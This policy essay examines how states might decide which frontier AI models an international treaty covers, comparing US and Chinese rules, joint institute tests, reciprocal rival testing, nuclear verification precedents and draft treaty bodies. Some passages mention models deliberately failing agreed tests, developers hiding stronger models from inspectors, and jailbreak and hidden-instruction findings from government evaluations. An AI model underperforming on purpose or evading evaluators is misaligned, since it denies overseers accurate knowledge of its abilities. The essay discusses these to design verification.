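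On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, although it had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, and the model came out the next day. Google also let the government see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Both companies cooperated voluntarily, but the government had already used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, argued that the voluntary programme was in practice involuntary preapproval. The Center for American Progress, whose politics are very different, reached the same conclusion.

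They are probably right about the pressure, but the legal position still matters. Just Security, a legal publication, noted that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to impose a licensing system lawfully, and expected the courts to stop any attempt without one. Anthropic's models were removed under export law, which the Commerce Department applies and which had no formal link to the NSA's benchmark. The US test therefore imposes no duties, and the government can restrict models without relying on it. A treaty partner would want a statute that links the test to the power to restrict models.

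The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* offers a more hopeful reading. It describes the government benchmark as groundwork for a workable mandatory system, which would need an official measure of when a model has become dangerous. If Congress later required developers to submit their models, the agencies would already have a measure to build on. That seems correct, but it would be risky to base a mandatory system on a measure that nobody outside the government has examined.

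### China's filing rules

Unlike America's system, China's is mandatory and has little to do with dangerous capabilities. Under the interim measures for generative AI that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public in mainland China a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use such AI without offering it to the public.

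The assessment focuses on content. A technical document that the standards committee TC260 issued in 2024 lists 31 risks, many of them political or social, and requires providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 or more of these questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The provider may run the assessment itself or hire someone else, so the Chinese rules involve considerable self-certification, followed by a state review.

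As domestic regulation, China's filing requirement is more demanding than the American order because a company that skips it breaks the law. It would be nearly useless for a treaty on dangerous capabilities. A model that was very good at hacking but handled political topics carefully would pass, and a laboratory that kept its best model for internal use would not have to file. Under jurisdictional certification, inspectors could find that China's regulator is capable and has real powers but measures the wrong thing. China also had no official AI safety institute in early 2025, although Scholefield and colleagues cite research that identified five Chinese bodies, including TC260, that together do similar work.

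### What happened when institutes tested the same model

A group of governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes partly to make their testing methods compatible. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, through public benchmarks. Anyone can download its weights, so no institute depended on a developer for access. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the results of two tests that all three ran, GSM8K and SQuAD2.0. GSM8K is a set of mathematical word problems at primary-school level. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that can't be answered from the text, to check whether the model makes up an answer. Its F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct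 with how much of the correct answer the model gave.

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Set-up for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, written reasoning, detailed instructions |

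The first gap, on GSM8K, was a testing error. All three institutes had given the model eight worked examples and let it reason in writing. The American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight examples, but their scores differed by more than five points. The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After the fix, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points, to within a fraction of a point of the American one.

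The institutes deliberately wrote their SQuAD2.0 prompts differently, to see how much it mattered. The gap in their scores shows how much prompting alone can change the results of the same weights on the same questions, but not how far the institutes would disagree if each were trying to get the best result. If a treaty had set its threshold at an F1 score of 80, the American institute would have ruled the model covered, and the other two would not. The British and American scores differ by 9.4 points, but the stated margins of error are less than half a point because they reflect chance within one set-up and leave out the effect of the set-up itself.

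The conditions were also close to ideal. The institutes were friendly and met every week. The questions had known answers, and the Network acknowledged that models were probably already near the maximum scores on GSM8K and SQuAD2.0, which left less room for results to diverge. Tests in which a model spends hours attacking a computer network have many more settings that institutes could disagree about, and Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest how large the differences can become.

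A later exercise tested whether models that follow safety rules in English also follow them in other languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders, institutes and government offices from Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as participants, and Australia as a contributor. The list includes neither the United States nor China. Safeguards matter less directly to whether a treaty covers a model, but language affects measured capability too. In the 2024 pilot, the American institute also ran Llama on a test in fourteen languages, and the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. An institute that tested a model only in one of its weaker languages could conclude in good faith that the model fell below the treaty's threshold.

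### When a state could accept another's verdict

On this evidence, states should not yet accept a bare verdict of "covered" or "not covered" from each other's institutes. The American and Singaporean scores on GSM8K agreed in the end because each side could see the other's code and transcripts. If Singapore had been the model's home state and the others had accepted its first score of 89.9%, nobody would have found the fault, and the model would have wrongly fallen outside a treaty with a threshold of 95%.

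Mutual recognition is more demanding for electrical equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for that industry, has its testing bodies review each other's work and forbids states to repeat tests that another body has done, as Trager and colleagues describe. A ban on repeat testing makes sense only after peer review has shown that the bodies get the same results. AI institutes have not reached that point, and for now repeating each other's tests is how they can find out whether their results agree.

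A treaty could limit repeat tests to the cases where they might change the ruling. Suppose the line is at T and the home institute reports a score of s. Other states would accept its verdict without a new test only if

|s − T| > m

where m is a margin taken from joint exercises. With T at 80 and m at 10, a score of 95 would settle the matter, while any score between 70 and 90 would require a second institute to run the test. All three SQuAD2.0 results fall in that range. The rule saves work on models that are clearly harmless or clearly dangerous. It saves less at the frontier, because states will tend to draw the line close to the best current models.

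If the second test disagreed with the first, the higher score should usually count. A weak prompt or a short limit on the model's output can hide an ability, but it is hard to write a prompt that gives a model an ability it lacks. A model can also score too high because it saw the answers in training or cheated, so both institutes would need to read the transcripts before accepting the higher score. After its pilot, the Network suggested that institutes register their methods before testing and agree on how to report negative results. It also found that scores from several prompting strategies described the model better than a score from one strategy did.

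All of this requires openness about the test, and the American order keeps the test secret. The United States might share a secret benchmark with close allies, whose intelligence services already exchange more sensitive information. It is very unlikely to share one with China, and Scholefield and colleagues think a treaty needs both countries to be effective. As a partial remedy, Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without revealing its technical reasons, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency considers intelligence from states without learning all their sources. They concede that such a recommendation may persuade fewer people.

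Even the ordinary exchange of results has become harder. The American institute has stopped publishing its research, has no permanent head and was recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press report that N+ carried in Spanish as *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. Allied institutes could still receive its findings in private, but China would get a yes or no from the United States, based on a test China had never seen. In return, China could offer a filing that mostly concerns what a chatbot may say in public.

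## Rival states testing each other's models

Under reciprocal testing, Chinese testers would examine American models and American testers would examine Chinese models on the same terms, so China would not have to accept Washington's judgment of whether a model falls under the treaty. No pair of rival states is known to do this with AI. Rivals have measured each other's nuclear explosions in this way, though, and the United States already tests Chinese models that anyone can download.

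### Why a rival would look hard

A government may prefer that its leading company's model stays outside the treaty. If the model scores just below the threshold with a plain prompt, the government's testing institute has little reason to spend another week on better prompts and tools. A rival's team would spend that week, because any ability it misses is an advantage for the other side. The most common testing error is to miss abilities because the prompts and tools were too weak, and a tester who wants a higher score is less likely to make it.

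Each government would believe its own inspectors more readily than the staff of an international body, whom the other side might have recruited or pressured. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a safety pact doesn't need trust if cheating is likely enough to be detected and the penalties are severe enough. Wagman, a former chair of the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, proposes that the two governments agree on early warning signs, such as a sharp rise in dangerous cyber ability, and slow specified work when those signs appear. Reciprocal testing would let each side check the other's models for these signs itself.

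The US and China already distrust each other's models, and that suspicion would motivate their testers. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back* that American officials fear Chinese models are unsafe or built on stolen technology. Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, which they say allow American surveillance. He expects each country to eventually ban the other's best models unless they get some security guarantee.

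But a rival also has a reason to find dangers that aren't there. Bringing a model under the treaty would slow a competitor, and a testing team could raise the model's score by counting cheating as success or by choosing tasks that suit it. The other side can apply the same scoring rule on its return visit, which discourages this a little, but only while both countries have models near the threshold. If five American models and no Chinese ones were close to it, China could demand a harsh rule without bringing any of its own models under the treaty.

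### How a visit could work

The two states would first agree on a set of tests, the scoring rule, the threshold and how many visits each may make in a year. Equal numbers of visits are easy to negotiate, but they don't produce equal scrutiny if one country has three leading developers and the other has ten. A quota tied to the number of models above a compute threshold would be fairer but harder to win support for at home.

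Under this treaty, a developer might want a low score, and if the test tasks are agreed in advance, it could train its model to fail them while leaving it able to do similar ones. Developers normally want high scores, so evaluators usually worry instead that a model has seen the answers. To make deliberate failure harder, the states could agree on a large pool of tasks and draw some at random on the day. The visitors could also bring tasks that the host has never seen, but a good hacking task may depend on an unpublished software flaw, and using it would reveal to the host that the visitors know about the flaw.

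The visiting team would then work at the host's premises on offline computers. The developer would keep the weights, provide its best harness and explain the settings. The visitors would need permission to change the prompts, add tools and raise the number of attempts, because otherwise they would only be observing the host's own test.

The inspectors would also have to establish that they were testing the right model. Before the visit, the host could give them a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspectors would then check that the file loaded on the test computer had the same hash. A match would show that nobody had swapped the file since the host declared it, but not that the company uses that file in its products or its own research. To check that, the inspectors would also have to compare hashes in the company's data centres,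 on machines that the host controls.

At the end, both teams would sign a record with the hash, the settings, every transcript and the score. If they disagreed about whether an attempt had succeeded, the record would include both views. This would at least stop the two governments from publishing figures from different harnesses as if they were comparable.

The treaty would still need a rule for when the teams reach different verdicts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives both powers a veto in a related case. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The larger permitted runs need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The draft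 assumes little trust between the two countries and supports separate verification by each.

Applied to a coverage test, the same principle would cover a model if either team found it above the threshold. Suppose each team misses a dangerous model 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both would miss it in

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

or 9% of cases. The price is more false alarms. If each team wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time, at least one of them will do so in

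1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19

or 19% of cases. Both figures assume honest mistakes, and two teams that use the same tests will tend to make the same ones. A team that flags every model for political reasons would leave every model covered. Under MIRI's draft that might be tolerable, because its purpose is to stop AI from advancing and a refusal errs on the safe side. A treaty that wants to let most models through would have to require the objecting team to show a transcript of the dangerous ability, which the other side could then reproduce.

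### Checking a claim without seeing the model

Hosts would accept visits more easily if the visitors learned less. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that works on international AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper on this problem by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They propose turning broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims" and discuss three complementary ways to verify them, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.

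For a decision on whether the treaty covers a model, oversight would mean inspectors who watch the test, read the transcripts and question the developer's staff. A proof would be a calculation that convinces an outsider that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, the developer might prove that the model with a given hash produced a given transcript. Dong, of Tsinghua University, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already show an outside party that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Infrastructure would mean checks in the chips and data centres, such as a record of how much computing went into a training run.

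These methods suit different parts of the decision. Infrastructure could settle a dispute about training compute, because machines can log it. A proof could show that nobody edited a transcript, but people with time and access would still have to judge whether the testers had asked the right questions and whether the model had performed as well as it could. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that it will take more research and testing to find arrangements both countries would accept.

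That research may be a good place for the rivals to start. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, weighed the risk that cooperation would spread dangerous capabilities or sensitive information and concluded that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for joint work. Sharing a protocol for running a test reveals much less than sharing the test questions.

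### The 150-kiloton quarrel

The closest historical parallel is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in July 1974. From 31 March 1976, it banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side had to know whether the other's devices exceeded the limit, just as states would have to know whether a rival's AI model exceeded a capability threshold.

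Neither side could visit the other's tests under the original treaty. Each measured the other's explosions from a distance, using the seismic waves that reached its own instruments. The two states had agreed that once they ratified the treaty, they would exchange data on the geology of their test sites and on a few explosions of known yield, which would have calibrated those measurements. But the US Senate didn't ratify it for 16 years, partly because critics said that nobody could verify it, an objection that the data would have helped to answer.

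Meanwhile both governments said that they would respect the limit, and the quarrel was over how to turn a seismic magnitude into a yield. Seismologists use a relation of the form

m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

where m is the magnitude of the seismic signal and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constants a and b depend on the rock. One widely used pair of estimates gives a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for the American test site in Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the signal, so the same explosion looks bigger in Kazakhstan.

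With these constants, a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.08. The Nevada formula would convert that magnitude to a yield of about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American officials corrected for the difference, but they and many outside seismologists disagreed about how large the correction should be. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Many seismologists thought the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with it.

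The administration wanted to measure Soviet explosions on site, using a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how quickly the cable gets shorter. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so engineers can calculate the yield from its speed. The treaty's critics in Washington trusted this method more than seismology, but many seismologists considered it unnecessary if the Soviet site could be calibrated.

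In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union tried out measuring each other's nuclear explosions. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion, code-named Kearsarge, in Nevada, and on 14 September an American team measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The two states chose yields between 100 and 150 kilotons, near the treaty limit, where accuracy mattered most. Each side measured both explosions with its own equipment near the bomb, and seismic stations recorded them from far away.

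The experiment showed that a rival's team could measure a weapon test at the host's site without learning the weapon's design. It also gave seismologists explosions at both sites whose yields had been measured independently, so they could compare the seismic signal directly with the yield. The experiment didn't formally clear the Soviet tests that Washington had complained about. On 1 June 1990 the two presidents signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 that September, and it took effect on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet test under the new protocol.

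A similar experiment with AI would begin with a model that both countries can run, such as one with downloadable weights. American and Chinese teams would test it separately, compare transcripts and find out how far their scores differed before any company's interests were at stake. Then each would test one closed model on the other's premises. The parties to the original treaty agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation. This spared them a crisis over every small measurement error, and a coverage treaty would need a similar allowance for models that turn out to be just above the threshold.

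The comparison with explosions fails because a model has no single score to measure. An explosion has one yield, and two honest teams can use the physics of shock waves to agree on it. A model's score depends on its harness, the software it runs in, as Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The effect of a harness differs between models, so no joint experiment can find a constant that converts scores from one harness to another for the next model. An explosion's yield is also fixed by the time inspectors measure it, whereas a developer can improve a model's software a week after they leave.

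The Soviet Union couldn't hide a 150-kiloton nuclear test, because foreign instruments could detect the signal through the ground. A capability test of an AI model produces no signal that can be detected outside the building, so a developer could show visiting testers a weaker model and secretly keep a stronger one for internal use.

### Missile data and nuclear inspectors

Missile treaties addressed the different problem of learning about a rival's weapon from the rival's own data. During a test flight, a missile transmits telemetry, which includes measurements such as its acceleration and fuel use. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to broadcast nearly all of their telemetry without encryption and to give each other the recordings afterwards, with the information needed to interpret them. New START, signed in 2010, limited the exchange to an equal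 number of launches for each side, up to five a year.

Transcripts would be the nearest AI equivalent of missile telemetry, and an equal annual exchange would be a modest first step. However, each side could check the other's telemetry recordings by tracking the missile with radars and satellites, while it would have no independent way to check a transcript from a developer's computer. The most important transcripts would also be the hardest to hand over, because they may contain a working cyberattack or a recipe for a weapon, which telemetry never did.

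In 1991, after years of improving relations, Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency, ABACC, to check that neither was diverting nuclear material to weapons. Both had run secretive nuclear programmes. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, and the agency organises the work and keeps the records. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the same plants, so other governments don't have to rely on the two countries' assurances.

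Brazil has also kept parts of its uranium centrifuges behind screens, which suggests that inspectors can do useful work without seeing the most sensitive equipment. They can detect missing uranium by measuring how much goes in and comes out. This method wouldn't work for model weights, because copying a file leaves the original intact. ABACC's inspectors also verify a quantity of material, while AI testers would have to measure what a system can do. ABACC's organisation is probably the part worth copying, with inspectors from each country, a shared office and a single record.

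### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the American testing institute, has tested Chinese models without asking their developers. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could download and run them itself. It compared them with American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and government agencies.

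CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Software agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing.

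CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It found that the model was the most capable from China at the time of its release but less capable than the leading American models. It also found that the model censored its answers heavily in Chinese but much less in other languages, a difference that a team testing only in English would have missed.

Both evaluations show that a rival can do real technical work without the developer's help. They also weaken the assumption that a rival always has a reason to conclude that a model is strong. The Trump administration was promoting American AI abroad, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI's figures may well be accurate, but a government that wants customers to avoid a rival's model benefits when the model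 looks weak and unsafe. The same government would benefit from the model looking strong if it wanted a treaty to restrict it. Testers would need to know which result their ministers wanted, and foreign readers would certainly ask.

The DeepSeek report drew criticism outside China as well. Eric Hartford, an American developer who adapts open models, called it a political attack and pointed out that it had found no backdoors or data theft. He had a point about the presentation. A model that jailbreaks easily is a real concern, but jailbreaking is weak evidence of whether the model's abilities cross a treaty threshold. The comparison with American models is also of limited use, because a treaty needs a score against a fixed threshold, and a model can be far behind the leader and still exceed it.

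Testing a rival's models this way depends on downloadable weights. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, with access only for approved users. If that happens, CAISI would no longer be able to test them. China already has this problem with the leading American models, whose makers officially bar Chinese users. Chinese users reach them through foreign proxies, but a tester using a proxy can't be sure which version it has reached, and the company can cut it off. If China closes its models too, both countries would need permission to test each other's best models, which gives them a reason to negotiate.

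MacCarthy suggests making access to the market depend on testing. A neutral technical body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors would test all models against them. American law could require sites that distribute open models, such as Hugging Face, to host only certified ones. That would let the United States test Chinese models without a visit to China, but only those that a Chinese company wants to distribute in America.

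### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China now have an official dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traced it to their May 2026 summit in Beijing and warned that the talks would be vulnerable to concerns over access and verification. The first session was held in the United States in September as part of the regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it.

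Xi's state visit to the United States that month produced two commitments: a continuing dialogue, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither commitment lets one country test the other's models.

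Even the incident channel would take preparation by both governments. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that they would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. The second step is a small version of the coverage problem, because the two states would have to draw the same line between serious and minor incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

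Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But the understanding he announced afterwards was that humans should stay involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the understanding. Two days before the summit began, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

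The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. No result seems to have been published by early December. So since September the dialogue has produced plans for a channel and another meeting, but no public agreement on tests.

Some people want the dialogue to go further. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for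 the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) favours a less ambitious approach that he calls "AI safety in parallel".

玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that expected the November talks between China and the United States to take up shared categories and grades of AI risk. It argued that later coordination is impossible if the two countries don't agree on what a "major risk" is. They could agree on a definition without giving each other access to their laboratories, and a visiting team would need one before it could decide which tests to bring.

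## A dedicated international testing body

A dedicated international body would test models for all the treaty's members, using one set of tests and one threshold, and its verdict on a model would apply in every member state. If the United States and China tested each other's models instead, every other government would have to rely on reports from two rivals with an interest in the result.

### One tester in place of many

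Under mutual recognition, each state has to trust the testing institutes of all the others. A group of n states contains

n × (n − 1) / 2

pairs, which makes 190 pairs for 20 states and 18,528 for the 193 members of the United Nations. With a single tester, each state has only one institution to assess. The difference is smaller in practice, because few countries are home to a leading developer and only their institutes would issue many verdicts. It would grow as more countries built powerful models.

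A common tester would also end discrepancies like those between the three institutes' reading scores in the 2024 pilot by using a single prompt, but that prompt might be a poor one. With no other institute running the same test, the tester could also pass an error like Singapore's on to every member. It could guard against this by having two of its own teams test each model separately and compare transcripts before it announces a verdict, which would roughly double the work.

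The countries with the most to gain from an international testing body have no testing institute of their own. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, notes that Britain and the United States test leading models through voluntary agreements with the companies, and asks why the other 191 states shouldn't have the same assurance. His count overlooks the institutes in Singapore, Japan and elsewhere, but most states have none. He adds that two weeks after the American export controls of June, the Commerce Department released Anthropic's most capable model to roughly a hundred American institutions, and other countries had no say. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) makes a similar case for Africa, where most countries use frontier models without producing them but may bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, cyberattacks and automated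 decisions.

An international body would test models from every developer, which would help it spot odd results. If a model did badly at hacking but far better than its rivals at closely related programming tasks, the testers would have reason to suspect weak elicitation or deliberate failure.

Governments already let international officials do comparable work at sensitive sites, although most of it is easier than finding out what an AI model can do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to AMC Insights (2026). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 international civil servants enforcing its treaty.

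### MIRI's technical body

MIRI's draft agreement, the source of the two-inspector rule, also contains a detailed design for an international tester, which Scher and colleagues call the Coalition Technical Body. An Executive Council oversees the body. The Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and may admit others. It acts only by consensus, and each member can veto any decision of the technical body. The Council also appoints the body's Director-General and can recall them.

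Article XIII lets the technical body require evaluations of any model from a declared training run. Its officials run them at its facilities or in monitored data centres, and it chooses the methods. Governments may learn which tests it ran and receive a summary of the results. They cannot access a model they did not train unless its owner agrees. The Director-General may release more detail, even to the public, if this might be necessary to reduce the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction.

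The technical body therefore holds most of the powers involved in testing. States must report any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, and hand over the training code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. Under the draft, compute determines whether the agreement covers a particular model. The test results instead inform decisions under Article XIII about whether to revise the limits on training, chips and research.

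The tests can still have a more direct effect. Article IV lets the technical body request copies of a model during training and order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The order can apply to a whole class of training runs. A project that uses a legal amount of compute could therefore be paused because of what its model can do, which is close to deciding coverage by capability. But the draft sets no threshold for "worrisome", and a state whose project had been paused would want one.

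The rules on secrecy also conflict. Article XIII protects test results from disclosure to other governments, while Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. Read literally, Article X would give both countries the full results of a test on a French or Japanese model. A third country would want this settled before it signed.

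### Why the draft counts compute

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by capability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capability before training. They want the limits to apply before training because once running a model can cause a catastrophe, inspectors would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones, which requires more intrusive checks.

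Their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

The tests are there to correct for what compute misses. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a limit meant to stay at the same level of ability would have to fall too. After t years it would be

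L(t) = 10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

This gives about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. After a little over four years the limit would reach 10²², the level at which monitoring begins under the draft. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which should slow the decline, but some progress may continue. Somebody may also discover a way of prompting an old model that makes it much more capable. The technical body could detect this through regular tests. If waiting posed a security risk, the Director-General could lower the limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

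This suits an agreement that aims to stop progress. A treaty meant to allow most models and impose duties only for the dangerous ones would need a verdict on each borderline model. Its testing body would therefore need the power to issue rulings, which MIRI's proposed body lacks.

### Who would rule under other plans

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a second draft by MIRI's researchers, gives its agency similar technical staff but puts different people in charge of them. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders. The draft models its International Superintelligence Agency on the OPCW. All member states sit in a conference with one vote each, and they elect ten of the fifteen members of an executive council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other five seats. The council decides most matters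 by majority, so neither the United States nor China could block those decisions alone.

A Narrow Path, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, begins with a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models. During the moratorium, a developer would have to satisfy a national regulator before a large training run. A treaty would then create a tribunal to hear disputes and an international commission to set and manage the compute limits. National regulators would do much of the work on individual models.

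The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, would sort AI systems by level of risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, higher-risk ones would need licences, and only a joint international laboratory could build the very risky ones. The paper suggests a council to make the main political decisions, a commission to give scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and a separate mechanism to settle disputes. The agency seems best suited to run the tests. Whether the agency or the council decides a model's level of risk would matter a great deal, because a private company could no longer own a model placed in the top group.

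The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by Just Security, argue instead for constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI that others can verify, report and independently audit. Under independent audits, someone other than the developer would do the checking, but such audits are compatible with almost any answer to who decides whether a model falls under the treaty.

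The governments that favour an international agency have been less specific. According to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed independent evaluations, mandatory risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* describes a weaker declaration, led by the same two countries and backed by more than 30. It urges states to explore whether they need a new institution, so a state could sign it without accepting any foreign assessment of its companies' models.

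### How older treaties divide the work

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the declaration with measurements, samples, seals and cameras. The inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The Board, not the inspectors, decides whether the state has broken its agreement, and it can refer the state to the UN Security Council.

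For AI, a state would declare which of its companies' models the treaty covers, and the body would test a selection of them and some that the state left out. A political board would rule on any discrepancy. This would save a lot of testing, but inspectors might look only at what the state shows them. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. Governments later agreed on a template for a protocol that gives inspectors wider access. An AI body that tested only declared models could likewise miss a model that a company used only internally.

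The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gives its technical staff less authority. The treaty is not yet in force, because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, but its International Data Centre in Vienna is already operating. The centre collects signals from seismic and other stations around the world, locates each event and screens out those that look natural, such as earthquakes too deep to be explosions. It sends the results to member states, which under the treaty make the final judgment about what each event was.

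A testing body could work in the same way, publishing its transcripts and scores and letting each government decide what they mean. No government would have to accept a foreign verdict, which might make the treaty easier to join. But the same model might then be covered in Brazil and exempt in India, leaving its developer unsure of its duties. A state without experts would also struggle to interpret a thousand pages of transcripts, although helping such states is one of the main reasons to have the body. States can disagree about a suspicious tremor and argue about it afterwards, but they need a single answer about which models the treaty restricts.

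The process in the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 comes closest to a coverage decision, since it sorts individual drugs into four schedules with different controls. A state or the World Health Organization (WHO) can start the process by notifying the UN. The WHO then assesses whether the drug causes dependence or similar harm, how widely people abuse it and how useful it is in medicine, and recommends controls. The drug goes onto a schedule only if two thirds of the 53 member states of the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote for it.

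The convention makes the WHO's assessment "determinative as to medical and scientific matters" but lets the Commission also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors. The Commission can therefore decline to control a drug that the WHO considers dangerous, but it isn't supposed to replace the WHO's science with its own. Expert advice can hold up under pressure, as it did with ketamine, an anaesthetic. In 2014 China asked for the strictest controls on it, while the WHO's experts advised against any international control, partly because hospitals in poor countries depend on the drug. By the Commission's meeting in March 2015, China was asking only for the mildest controls, and the Commission postponed the decision.

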